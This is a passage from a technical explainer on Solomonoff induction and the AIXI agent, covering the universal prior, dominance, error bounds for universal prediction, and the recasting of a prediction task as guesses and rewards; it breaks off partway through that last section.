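# Sequence prediction with a universal predictor and with a universal agent (Solomonoff induction and AIXI)

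## What are a universal predictor and a universal agent?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence whose source is unknown. It considers every explanation that a computer program can express, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts from the weighted total. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, a system that acts on an environment, receives observations and rewards in return, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. It uses the same weighted collection of programs, but each program describes how an environment responds to actions. Both are ideals that no computer can carry out exactly. They are called universal because they assume nothing about the source or environment except that some program could generate it.

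### Guessing the next symbol

The six symbols 010101 don't determine the seventh. Nearly everyone would predict 0, but a rule that writes 01 three times and then 1 forever fits them just as well. A fair coin could also have produced them, with probability 1/64.

The sequence is z₁z₂z₃…, where each symbol is either 0 or 1, and yₖ is the guess in step k. The source is a probability distribution μ, called the true distribution, which gives each finite string the probability that the sequence begins with it. A strictly alternating source gives 010101 probability 1 and 010100 probability 0, while a fair coin gives each of them 1/64. Other sources fall in between, such as one that alternates but slips one time in ten.

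If μ is known, the probability that the next symbol is zₖ, given the symbols so far, is μ(z₁…zₖ) divided by μ(z₁…zₖ₋₁). The informed predictor uses these probabilities to guess the more likely symbol. It still makes mistakes when the source is noisy, but no rule makes fewer on average, so it serves as the standard of comparison. Usually μ is unknown, which makes prediction harder.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that guessing bits covers inductive reasoning in general, since predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven means continuing a record, and one can rephrase classification problems in the same way. They also point out that a decision-maker cares about past data only for what they imply about future data. On this view, a good predictor needn't settle on a single theory of the source.

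Solomonoff induction is a compromise between two old maxims. Epicurus's advice was to keep every theory that agrees with the observations, while Occam's razor is to keep only the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every theory that the data don't contradict but gives simpler ones more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity.

### Programs and complexity

The measure comes from the length of computer programs. These programs run on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of computation, which here reads its program from a one-way input tape and writes its results on a one-way output tape. The machine can add symbols to its output but never erase them, which suits a sequence that unfolds in time. A universal machine can imitate any other machine T. If its input begins with a code for T, it processes the rest of the input as T would. The theory uses one fixed universal machine,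 U, for all its measurements.

The complexity K of an object, often called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U compute the object. Programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. This condition ensures that if each program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ), the weights sum to at most one, so they can be used as probabilities.

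A program that prints a million strictly alternating symbols needs a short fixed routine plus the number one million. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states that K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n, up to a constant. For a million that comes to about 29 bits. The endless sequence 010101… is simpler still, because its program needs no stopping point. But a million tosses of a fair coin almost always yield a string with no description much shorter than the string itself.

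The quantity that matters for prediction is K(μ), the complexity of the source μ, rather than the complexity of the sequence it produces. A noisy source can have short rules and still keep producing incompressible detail. For example, a fair coin's output is about as complex as a string can be, but the coin's distribution is very simple, since a few lines of code suffice to compute that every string of length n has probability 2^(−n).

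K also depends on the choice of U, but only up to a constant, since a fixed translation program turns code for one universal machine into code for another. The constant matters little for long strings, but for six symbols it can outweigh any other difference in program length. The definition even allows a contrived machine on which "01 three times, then 1 for ever" has the shorter program.

### The universal prior

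Now feed the universal machine random bits. Toss a fair coin for every cell of U's input tape, let the machine run, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with a given string z. That probability is the universal prior of z, written ξ(z) and in some works M(z):

ξ(z) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with z.

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that ℓ(p) coin tosses produce p. The sum includes only minimal programs, which end with the last bit the machine reads before it writes the last symbol of z. Otherwise the sum would count the same program again for each way of adding unused bits to its end.

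Suppose that, in the running example, the program for endless alternation takes 10 bits and the program for "01 three times, then 1 for ever" takes 16. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−16), a ratio of 64 to 1. If these were the only two programs that fitted 010101, the universal prior would put probability 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent, on 0 as the seventh symbol. Once the 0 appears, the second program drops out of the sum, but there is always some other program that alternates for exactly n symbols and then breaks the pattern. Such a program has to contain the number n, and K(n) grows without limit as n does, though slowly and with dips at numbers like 2^20 that have short descriptions. Programs that break the pattern later therefore tend to be longer and get less weight.

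The universal prior ξ isn't quite a probability distribution. A probability distribution ρ on sequences satisfies ρ(z0) + ρ(z1) = ρ(z), because the string z must continue with either 0 or 1. For ξ, the left side is smaller than the right. As Hutter explains in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, some programs write z and then stop, or run forever without writing anything more, and their weight goes to neither continuation. A function whose total may fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. The original ξ is lower-semicomputable, which means that a program can approach its value from below with better and better estimates, although there is no way to determine how large the remaining error is. One can rescale ξ so that the totals come to one, but the rescaled version loses this convenient property.

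There is a second way to write the same object, and it is often the easier one to reason with. Instead of programs that print strings, list all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures ν, which include every computable probability distribution, and average them:

ξ(z) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(z), summed over all such ν.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, restate the standard result that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. They also explain how a sum over deterministic programs can include a random source. Some programs in the sum just compute their output. Others are samplers, whose first part is code and whose remaining bits are coin tosses that supply the randomness. For example, the sum includes a fair coin through a very short piece of code that copies the rest of the input tape to the output.

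### Dominance and the universal predictor

Nearly everything that one can prove about Solomonoff induction rests on a property called dominance. For every computable μ and every string z, the universal prior of z is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. For the mixture form the proof takes two lines:

ξ(z) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(z)

≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(z).

The second line follows because μ is one of the ν in the sum and no term is negative, so dropping the other terms cannot increase the total. The word "about" allows for the constant factor between the two forms of the prior. The same argument also works in the program form. With probability 2^(−ℓ), the coin tosses begin with the ℓ-bit code of a machine that samples from μ, and U then behaves exactly like that machine.

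The statement is strong because the factor depends on the source but not on z or its length. If the alternating source has complexity 10, then ξ gives a probability of at least about 1/1024 to the first ten symbols of 010101…, and also to the first million. The fair-coin distribution gives the first million symbols a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). A string's probability is the product of the probabilities of each symbol given the symbols before it. If that product never falls below about 1/1024, the correct symbol can have had a low probability at only a few steps. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call this property the key to the method's strong convergence results. These results assume that μ is computable, which is a weak assumption compared with those of ordinary statistics, which usually begins by choosing a family of models.

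The universal predictor uses the prior ξ to guess the next symbol. Given z₁…zₖ₋₁, it compares ξ(z₁…zₖ₋₁0) with ξ(z₁…zₖ₋₁1) and guesses the symbol with the larger value. It differs from the informed predictor only in using ξ instead of μ, and because ξ dominates μ, the number of extra mistakes it makes is bounded in terms of K(μ). The guess is deterministic, so if ξ gives 0 a probability of 70 per cent, the universal predictor always guesses 0 rather than guessing 1 in three cases out of ten.

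Guessing the more probable symbol minimises expected loss when all mistakes carry the same loss. If missing a 1 carries nine times the loss of wrongly guessing 1, the rule that minimises expected loss is to guess 1 whenever the probability of a 1 exceeds one tenth. The prior is the same in both cases, and only the rule for turning probabilities into a guess changes.

### An agent that acts

Prediction differs from action because guesses about a sequence such as 010101… don't change it, while a move in chess affects the opponent's reply. Hutter starts from a loop that covers both. In cycle k, the agent produces an output yₖ, its action, and the environment returns an input xₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Then cycle k+1 begins. Both the output and the input may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the input can't depend on future outputs.

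The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards from the present cycle k to some final cycle m. Its horizon is the number of future steps it takes into account. Suppose the agent plays chess and its only reward is a 1 for winning at the end of a game. With a horizon of one step, it sees no difference between most moves and plays badly, but if its horizon is comfortably longer than a game, it has a reason to prepare an attack.

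Here the environment's distribution μ specifies the probability of the inputs x₁…xₖ given the agent's outputs y₁…yₖ. If μ is known, choosing outputs is a problem in ordinary decision theory. The informed agent, AIμ, is the counterpart of the informed predictor and follows a policy that maximizes expected total reward.

For an unknown environment one needs a prior that plays the part ξ played for sequences. The change is small. A program q no longer prints a sequence on its own; it reads the agent's outputs one by one and writes an input in response to each. The action-conditional universal prior adds up the weights of all such programs that fit:

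ξ(x₁…xₖ | y₁…yₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q that answer the outputs y₁…yₖ with the inputs x₁…xₖ.

Each q is a candidate world. One might be the program "pay 1 whenever the output is 1", and another might be a complete chess opponent. As before, the prior has an equivalent form as a mixture, which is a sum over environments, each with weight about 2^(−K). Hutter uses this form in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*. Dominance also holds, by the same two-line proof. The vertical bar means that the prior gives probabilities to inputs once the outputs are fixed, but not to the outputs themselves.

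### AIXI's decision formula

AIXI, also written AIξ, is the informed agent with ξ in place of μ. In cycle k its output is

yₖ = arg max_{yₖ} Σ_{xₖ} max_{yₖ₊₁} Σ_{xₖ₊₁} … max_{yₘ} Σ_{xₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | y₁…yₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from the right, with the inputs and outputs of all past cycles held at their actual values.

The last factor, ξ(x₁…xₘ | y₁…yₘ), is the total weight of the programs that reproduce the whole past and would also produce the inputs xₖ…xₘ in response to the outputs yₖ…yₘ. AIXI learns only through this factor, because the sum excludes any program that would have produced a different input at some earlier point. Strictly, one should divide by the weight of the past to get a conditional probability, but that weight is the same for every candidate output, so it can't change the choice.

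The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from this particular future. The sums and maxima before it alternate. The innermost sum averages over the possible final inputs, and the maximum beside it picks the best final output. The next pair does the same for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The outermost operation is "arg max", which returns the output that achieves the maximum, where "max" would return only its value.

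The order of these operations matters, as a toy case shows. Suppose that two cycles remain and that two programs fit the past, one of 8 bits that gives a reward of 1 whenever the output is 1, and one of 10 bits that gives a reward of 1 whenever the output is 0. Their weights are in the ratio four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If both outputs are fixed in advance, the best plan is to output 1 twice, with an expected reward of 1.6. But the first reward reveals which program is true, so a second output chosen after it can always be right. Starting with 1 is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and starting with 0 is worth 1.2. The formula gives 1.8 because the maximum over the second output is inside the sum over the first input. The calculation therefore includes the value of finding something out, and AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore.

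The remaining choices are the universal machine, the horizon and the sets of possible inputs and outputs. To ensure that the sums and maxima exist, Hutter assumes that both sets and the horizon are finite, and that the rewards are non-negative and bounded.

### Where the ideas came from

Ray Solomonoff published the universal prior in "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" in 1964, as a general solution to the problem of induction. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed program length as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin developed closely related ideas from 1966. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the prior's predictions converge to those of the true distribution whenever that distribution is computable. Marcus Hutter combined this theory with decision theory in the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, and gave the full treatment in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The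 definitions have stayed largely stable since then. Troiani and Murfet, in September 2026, take theirs from a 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt.

### The same task for both

Prediction seems like the easiest task to give AIXI. If its outputs are guesses, and it receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one, then better predictions earn it more reward. The informed agent, AIμ, makes exactly the same guesses on a prediction task as the informed predictor. Replacing μ with ξ turns the informed predictor into the universal predictor and AIμ into AIXI, so one would expect these two to make the same guesses as well.

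Hutter reported in 2000 that they do not. One reason he gave is that the action-conditional prior covers inputs but not outputs. He still argued that AIXI is just as well suited to prediction, but he could prove only a weak error bound for it, in a very limited setting. In the general theory, the action-conditional prior converges to the true distribution, much as Solomonoff's does, but Hutter notes that this is not enough to show that AIXI's behaviour converges to that of the informed agent. It is therefore still an open question whether AIXI, given a prediction task, does what the universal predictor does, and if not, how much worse it can be.

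## How many mistakes does a universal predictor make?

If a K-bit program computes a whole sequence, the universal predictor makes at most about K wrong guesses on it, however long the sequence runs. If the source is noisy, even the informed predictor, which knows the source, usually never stops making mistakes, so we count how many more the universal predictor makes. This excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of mistakes the informed predictor makes. Both results come from dominance, which means that the universal prior of a string is at least about 2^(−K(μ)) times its probability under the true source μ.

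### A sequence without noise

Suppose a program of K bits computes the sequence z₁z₂z₃…, so the sequence is deterministic. The universal predictor is not given the program, only the prior ξ. We can most easily see how well it predicts by tracking the weight that remains in ξ as symbols come in.

Before the first symbol the total weight is at most 1. After k symbols it is ξ(z₁…zₖ), the combined weight of the explanations that still fit. In each step the remaining weight splits. Some of it goes to the continuation 0, some to the continuation 1, and some possibly to neither. The predictor guesses the continuation with the larger share. If that guess is wrong, the symbol that came had the smaller share (or an equal one), and the smaller of two shares can't exceed half of the total. So

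ξ(z₁…zₖ) ≤ ½ · ξ(z₁…zₖ₋₁) whenever guess k is wrong.

After a correct guess the weight may also fall, but it can't rise. If the predictor has made m mistakes in n steps, then

ξ(z₁…zₙ) ≤ 2^(−m).

Dominance supplies a floor. The true program never predicts a wrong symbol, so it stays in the sum for ever with its weight of about 2^(−K), and ξ(z₁…zₙ) can't drop below that. Together the two inequalities give 2^(−K) ≤ 2^(−m), up to a constant factor, and therefore

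m ≤ K + a constant.

If K = 20 and we ignore the constant for now, the true program has weight 2^(−20), or 1/1,048,576. The total weight is at most 1/2 after one mistake, 1/1,024 after ten, and 1/1,048,576 after twenty, when only the true program can remain. A twenty-first mistake is impossible because it would push the total below the weight of the true program, which is always part of the total. The predictor therefore makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

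Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives this argument for any countable class of candidate sources. If the true source has weight w, the predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With N candidate sequences of equal weight, this bound is log₂ N.

The argument limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur. For example, a sequence of one million 0s followed by 1s forever has a short program. Over the first million steps, the predictor will assign 0 an increasingly high probability, and it will then almost certainly get symbol 1,000,001 wrong. So no run of correct guesses, however long, shows that the predictor has made its last mistake.

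A count of mistakes is also rather coarse, since it treats a correct guess made with 51 per cent confidence like one made with 99 per cent. Let pₖ be the probability that ξ gives, just before step k, to the symbol that then appears. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard bound on the summed error probabilities:

Σₖ (1 − pₖ) ≤ K ln 2 + O(1),

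where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence. The proof uses the inequality 1 − p ≤ ln(1/p), which holds for every probability p. The product p₁p₂…pₙ is ξ(z₁…zₙ), so the sum of the terms ln(1/pₖ) is ln(1/ξ(z₁…zₙ)), and dominance keeps this below K ln 2 plus a constant.

For K = 20 the bound is 13.9, so at most 138 steps can have an error probability of 0.1 or more, because each such step adds at least 0.1 to the sum. The sum is also the expected number of mistakes made by a randomiser, a predictor that guesses 1 with the probability ξ assigns to 1. On a noise-free sequence the randomiser has a slightly better guarantee than the universal predictor, 13.9 against 20, but noise reverses the order, as a game with dice will show.

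### Noisy sources and Solomonoff's theorem

When a computable distribution μ generates the sequence with some randomness, the halving argument no longer works, because the true source's contribution to ξ shrinks too. A fair coin gives every symbol probability ½, so its contribution halves at every step, whether the guess was right or wrong. Dominance still bounds the ratio of μ to ξ.

Let aₖ be the true probability of a 1 in step k, given the symbols so far, and let bₖ be the probability that ξ gives to it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

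Σₖ E[(bₖ − aₖ)²] ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1).

E is the average over the sequences that μ generates, and the sum runs over infinitely many steps. Since its terms are non-negative, the sum can only be finite if they shrink towards zero, so the universal probabilities approach the true ones.

For K(μ) = 100 bits the right-hand side is 34.7, again without the constant. Each step in which the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum of squared differences, so the whole infinite sequence has, on average, fewer than about 3,470 such steps.

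Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, derives the theorem by way of relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability is from another. (He uses the rescaled version of ξ. Rescaling only raises the values, so dominance survives.) In step k the relative entropy is

hₖ = aₖ ln(aₖ/bₖ) + (1 − aₖ) ln((1 − aₖ)/(1 − bₖ)).

It is zero if aₖ = bₖ and positive otherwise. It is also the average, under the true source, of the logarithm of the true probability of the next symbol divided by its universal probability. Since logarithms of successive ratios add up to the logarithm of their product, the expected total over n steps is

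Hₙ = E[ln(μ(z₁…zₙ)/ξ(z₁…zₙ))].

By dominance, the fraction inside the logarithm is at most about 2^(K(μ)) for every string, regardless of length. Therefore Hₙ ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1) for every n.

The rest of the proof uses a known inequality, 2(aₖ − bₖ)² ≤ hₖ. For instance, if the true probability is 0.9 and the universal one is 0.5, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.37. Summing the inequality over all steps and dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound.

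One fixed function can converge to every computable μ because, as Hutter explains in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, different sources produce different typical sequences. The prediction bₖ depends on the symbols so far, and those symbols carry the information about which source produced them.

### Extra mistakes over the informed predictor

Convergence of the probabilities doesn't determine how many mistakes a predictor makes. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's theorem alone would allow error probabilities in step k of about 1/k² for the informed predictor and about 1/k for the universal predictor. The squared differences between these probabilities have a finite sum, as the theorem requires. But the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the error probabilities themselves, which would be about 1.6 for the informed predictor and infinite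 for the universal predictor.

A predictor's guess switches when its probability of a 1 crosses ½, so two predictors with nearly equal probabilities can make opposite guesses. Suppose the true probability aₖ of a 1 is 0.51 and the universal probability bₖ is 0.49. The guess based on aₖ is wrong 49 per cent of the time and the guess based on bₖ is wrong 51 per cent of the time, so the disagreement adds only 2 percentage points to the probability of error. In general, if the two guesses differ, ½ lies between aₖ and bₖ, so the extra error probability |2aₖ − 1| is at most twice the gap between them.

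Write Eₙ(Θξ) for the expected number of mistakes that the universal predictor makes in the first n steps, and Eₙ(Θμ) for the informed predictor's. The bound in *New Error Bounds* is

0 ≤ Eₙ(Θξ) − Eₙ(Θμ) < Hₙ + √(4 Eₙ(Θμ) Hₙ + Hₙ²),

where Hₙ < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1), as before.

The square root comes from a trade-off in the proof. Hutter shows that at each step k, the universal predictor's error probability is less than (1 + A) times the informed predictor's plus (1 + B) times hₖ, for any positive A and any B that is at least A/4 + 1/A. A small A keeps the factor on the informed predictor's mistakes close to one but makes the factor on the relative entropy large. A can be chosen freely after summing over all steps. When the informed predictor makes many mistakes, the total is smallest for A close to √(Hₙ/Eₙ(Θμ)), and substituting this value into the summed bound gives the square root.

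With K(μ) = 100 bits, and leaving out the constant, Hₙ is at most 69.3. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 mistakes, the term under the root is 4 × 10,000 × 69.3 + 69.3², or about 2.78 million. Its root is 1,667, and adding 69 gives 1,736. The universal predictor therefore makes fewer than 11,736 mistakes on average, at most 17.4 per cent more than the best possible rule. If noise makes the informed predictor err one time in ten, it makes its 10,000 mistakes over 100,000 steps, and the universal predictor's mistake rate over those steps is at most 11.7 per cent.

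The same calculation for other amounts of data, still with K(μ) = 100:

| Mistakes of the informed predictor | Limit on extra mistakes | Extra, relative to the informed predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | – |
| 100 | 250 | 250% |
| 10,000 | 1,736 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,721 | 1.7% |

The top row is the noise-free case, where the halving argument gives a bound of 100, so the general formula is somewhat loose there. The guarantee in the second row is weak, because after 1,000 steps in which the informed predictor is wrong one time in ten, the universal predictor could still be wrong up to 35 per cent of the time. The bound becomes useful only when the sequence is long compared with the complexity of the source. The gap between the two mistake rates then shrinks roughly as fast as 1/√n.

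Later papers often quote the looser form 2Hₙ + 2√(Eₙ(Θμ) Hₙ), which would give 1,804 instead of 1,736.

No rule makes fewer mistakes on average than the informed predictor, so the bound still holds if any other predictor replaces it on the right-hand side. So as long as the source is computable, no rule, even an uncomputable one, beats the universal predictor by more than this margin.

Hutter's dice game shows what the margin is worth in money. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white, and chooses which to roll by a deterministic rule. A player pays $3 a round and gets back $5 for naming the right colour. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour is right two-thirds of the time and gains 33 cents a round on average. If the same player instead names each colour at random with the probability that it comes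 up, he is right only five-ninths of the time and loses 22 cents a round on average.

Without knowing the rule, the universal predictor is in profit after at most about 330 × ln 2 × K(μ) rounds, plus a constant. For a rule with K(μ) = 10 bits, that is about 2,300 rounds plus the constant. The number is high because the average profit per round is small compared with how much the winnings vary from one roll to the next.

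In this game, the square-root bound overestimates the number of extra mistakes in the long run. Hutter shows that if the true probabilities always stay more than ε away from ½, the total number of extra mistakes is finite, at most K(μ) ln 2/ε². The dice have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which are 1/6 away from ½, so the bound is about 25 extra mistakes per bit of K(μ), however long the game lasts. The excess can keep growing only if the source keeps returning to probabilities near ½, where the two predictors are most likely to disagree and each disagreement adds the least to the expected number of mistakes.

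### Larger alphabets and other losses

Real sequences often have more than two symbols, like the letters of a text. One can encode each letter as a block of bits, but that changes the task. A letter predictor must predict the whole block at once, while a bit predictor receives each bit before predicting the next.

Hutter therefore redid the proofs for any finite alphabet. The difficult part was the inequality between squared differences and relative entropy. He sorts the symbols into two groups, those to which ξ gives at least as much probability as μ and the rest, and treats each group as a single symbol. This merging cannot increase the relative entropy, and it reduces the problem to the two-symbol case. The squared differences, now summed over all symbols, total at most K(μ) ln 2. This is twice the bound in Solomonoff's theorem, but only because the sum now counts every symbol and not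 just the 1. The bound on mistakes keeps its form and doesn't depend on the size of the alphabet.

Nor do all mistakes have to cost the same. In *Optimality*, Hutter lets a predictor choose an action in each step and suffer a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the next symbol. His example is the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. An umbrella costs 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and sunglasses cost nothing in sunshine and 1 in rain. The rule is again to minimise expected loss, which here means carrying the umbrella as soon as the probability of rain exceeds one eighth. The universal version of the rule uses ξ for that probability, and its total expected loss Lₙ(Λξ) satisfies

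Lₙ(Λξ) − Lₙ(Λμ) ≤ Hₙ + √(4 Lₙ(Λμ) Hₙ + Hₙ²),

where Λμ is the same rule with the true probabilities. This is the mistake bound over again, with losses instead of mistakes. The theorem needs the loss to be bounded, and it needs the actions to leave the sequence alone. Carrying an umbrella satisfies the second condition, since it has no effect on tomorrow's weather.

If the predictor may output a number such as 0.7, and the loss is the squared or logarithmic distance from the truth, its total excess loss over the informed predictor stays below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, with no square-root term. The extra loss arises when a predictor must output 0 or 1, because it can't express a small doubt.

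### Could another predictor do better?

For noise-free sequences, the halving bound is the best possible. If the candidates are all 2ⁿ binary strings of length n, then for any deterministic predictor, one of them has the opposite of the predicted symbol at every step. The predictor makes n mistakes on that string, which is exactly the halving bound, log₂ of the number of candidates. With n = 20, there are about a million strings, and every deterministic predictor gets all 20 symbols wrong on at least one of them.

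Hutter's construction for noisy sources is similar. In an example with 10,000 steps, one symbol has probability 0.55 and the other 0.45 in each step, and a hidden list determines which symbol is favoured. The mixture gives every possible list the same weight. Past symbols therefore don't help to predict later ones, and the mixture gives both symbols probability ½ in every step. If the predictor using the mixture breaks these ties by always guessing 0, and the hidden list favours 1 in every step, it makes 5,500 mistakes on average, compared with 4,500 for the informed predictor, which uses the true probabilities.

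The difference of 1,000 is exactly the maximum the theory allows. *Optimality* states the mistake bound with the summed squared differences Sₙ in place of Hₙ, which makes it slightly tighter because Sₙ is never larger than Hₙ. Here Sₙ is 10,000 × 2 × 0.05² = 50, so the bound is 50 + √(4 × 4,500 × 50 + 50²) = 50 + 950 = 1,000.

For predictors that adapt their guesses to the data, Hutter could prove only half of this amount, and he left open whether one can close the gap. The examples also use candidate classes built for the proof, with equal weights. They show that no better formula can hold for every class, but the universal prior may still do much better on the sources that people encounter in practice.

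The universal predictor is also Pareto-optimal, both for mistakes and for every bounded loss. This means that no other predictor does at least as well on every source in the class and strictly better on one. If one did, its average loss, weighted by the prior, would be lower than the universal predictor's, which is by definition the lowest possible.

This is a modest requirement, because the same proof works for every mixture that gives each source some positive weight. But it does limit how much a rival predictor can gain by specialising. Suppose that one source has complexity 10 and another has complexity 20. A rival that makes one extra mistake on the simpler source, and does worse nowhere else, may save up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mistakes on the more complex one. A rival that makes one extra mistake on the more complex source, and likewise does worse nowhere else, can save at most 1/1,024 of a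 mistake on the simpler one.

Hutter shows that 2^(−K) is the best choice of weights in one respect. The bounds all depend on ln(1/w), and for any source, this quantity is at most a constant larger with 2^(−K) than with any other weighting that a short program can compute. He concedes that this is something of a bootstrap argument, since it defends a preference for short programs by considering only weightings that have short programs themselves.

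### A guarantee without a source

These results for noisy data all assume that some μ generated the sequence. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) drops that assumption and allows any string z, even one that an adversary has picked. It compares the universal prior directly with other predictors by their logarithmic loss. A predictor that gives z probability ν(z) has a loss of log₂(1/ν(z)) bits.

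They also give the universal machine access to background information q, which one can picture as a snapshot of everything already on record. Write ξ_q for the universal prior on that machine. Now take a rival predictor with code p. The theorem is that

loss of ξ_q on z − loss of the rival on z ≤ I_q(p : z) + O(1),

where I_q(p : z) = log₂(ξ_{p,q}(z)/ξ_q(z)). This quantity is the number of bits of loss that the universal prior would save on z if it could read p as well as q. In other words, it is the information that the rival's code contains about the data beyond what was already available. The idea of the proof is dominance once more. A universal prior that can read p can also run it, so ξ_{p,q}(z) is at least a constant times the probability that the rival gives to z.

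On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a rival whose code happens to list the results has no loss, while the universal prior loses about 1,000 bits. The list accounts for the whole difference. Another rival might have a short program and a million random bits unrelated to the data. The older bound limits the regret (the excess loss) by the complexity of the rival's code, which is about a million bits here, too large for the bound to be useful. The new bound stays small because irrelevant bits carry no information about z. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create such information from nothing, even with randomness. A rival can therefore beat ξ_q by a wide margin only if it starts with information about z.

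The guarantee for logarithmic loss, however, doesn't carry over to the number of mistakes. Suppose that an adversary always writes the symbol to which the universal prior gives the smaller probability. Every guess is then wrong. By the halving argument, ξ(z₁…zₙ) is at most 2^(−n), so the logarithmic loss is at least n bits. The guarantee still holds for this loss, and it implies that no simple predictor does noticeably better than the n bits lost by giving each symbol probability 1/2. But at least one of the two rules "always guess 0" and "always guess 1" is right at least half the time, so it makes at most n/2 mistakes while the universal predictor makes n.

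Prediction with expert advice, a separate branch of learning theory, avoids this trap by letting the predictor hedge. The predictor combines the guesses of a finite set of experts into a number between 0 and 1, and its loss in each step is the distance between that number and the symbol. Hutter quotes an early bound that holds for every sequence. If the best of N experts has a total loss of L, the combined predictor loses at most L + 2.8 ln N + 4√(L ln N). This bound has the same form as the earlier one but doesn't assume a source. With 2¹⁰⁰ experts and L = 10,000, the predictor loses at most 3,524 more than the best expert, about twice the limit of 1,736 in the earlier example. Later work improved the constants.

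### How far the guarantees reach

The additive constant, which comes from the choice of universal machine, matters most for simple sources. If it were 500, the halving argument would give a bound of 520 mistakes on a sequence of complexity 20, which guarantees nothing for a record of 400 symbols.

Ebtekar and colleagues put the word "constants" in quotation marks for a related reason. A specialised method may draw on a lot of background knowledge, and a program for a bare machine would have to include all of it. They therefore supply the background separately, as q, so that only the length of the program that uses it counts.

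Hutter (2000) notes in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* that one can approximate K from above but can't compute it. The length of any program for a source μ gives an upper bound on K(μ), and so on the number of mistakes, but in general nobody can be sure that a much shorter program doesn't exist.

Hutter's bounds also cover some uncomputable sources. If the total relative entropy between the true source and some computable source is at most c, the bounds hold when we use the computable source's complexity and add c to Hₙ. A coin whose bias is an uncomputable number is a harder case, since any computable approximation eventually fails. But n tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so an approximation with about ½ log₂ n binary digits is good enough for n tosses. Hₙ then grows roughly like ½ ln n, which is only about 7 after a million tosses. No computable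 source is close to the adversary's sequence in this way. The sequence itself can't be computed by any program, because the universal predictor would then have made only about K mistakes on it.

The halving argument applies to each computable sequence individually, but the bounds for noisy sources are averages over everything the source might produce, so a particular run can turn out worse. Hutter also bounds the probability of a bad run. If c is the bound on the summed squared differences, the probability that more than c/(ε²δ) steps have a gap larger than ε is below δ. With c = 34.7, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 per cent, that is about 347,000 steps, a hundred times the average figure.

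It also follows that the universal probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1, though convergence can fail on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could land on 0 forever. The universal predictor would then become almost certain that the next bit is 0, while the true probability would stay at ½.

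## How is a prediction task given to AIXI?

AIXI works with actions, observations and rewards, so a prediction task must be restated in those terms. An agent that knows the true distribution μ still makes the same guesses as the informed predictor, and its expected total reward is the number of steps minus the expected number of mistakes.

### From guesses to rewards

The environment contains a sequence z₁z₂z₃… of 0s and 1s that μ generates. In cycle k the agent outputs yₖ, its guess for zₖ, and receives the reward rₖ = 1 if yₖ = zₖ and rₖ = 0 if not. Hutter leaves the observation empty, so the agent receives only the reward.

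The agent never sees zₖ, but it can infer it from its guess and its reward. As there are only two symbols, a reward of 1 means that zₖ is the symbol it guessed, and a reward of 0 means that zₖ is the other one. So zₖ is 1 if the guess and the reward are equal, and 0 if they differ. Suppose the source usually alternates but repeats its last symbol one time in ten, so that the best guess is always the opposite of the last symbol. An agent that has just guessed 0 and received a reward of 0 can infer that the symbol was 1, so it should guess 0 again.

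This trick works only when there are two possible symbols. If the sequence consists of letters, a reward of 0 only rules out the guessed letter, so the environment would have to show the agent the true letter for the rest of the argument to hold.

The informed agent, AIμ, needs the probability of its inputs given its outputs, while the informed predictor's μ covers only strings of symbols. Since guesses and rewards together determine the symbols, Hutter can define one in terms of the other:

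μ(r₁…rₖ | y₁…yₖ) = μ(z₁…zₖ), where zᵢ = 1 if yᵢ = rᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 if yᵢ ≠ rᵢ.

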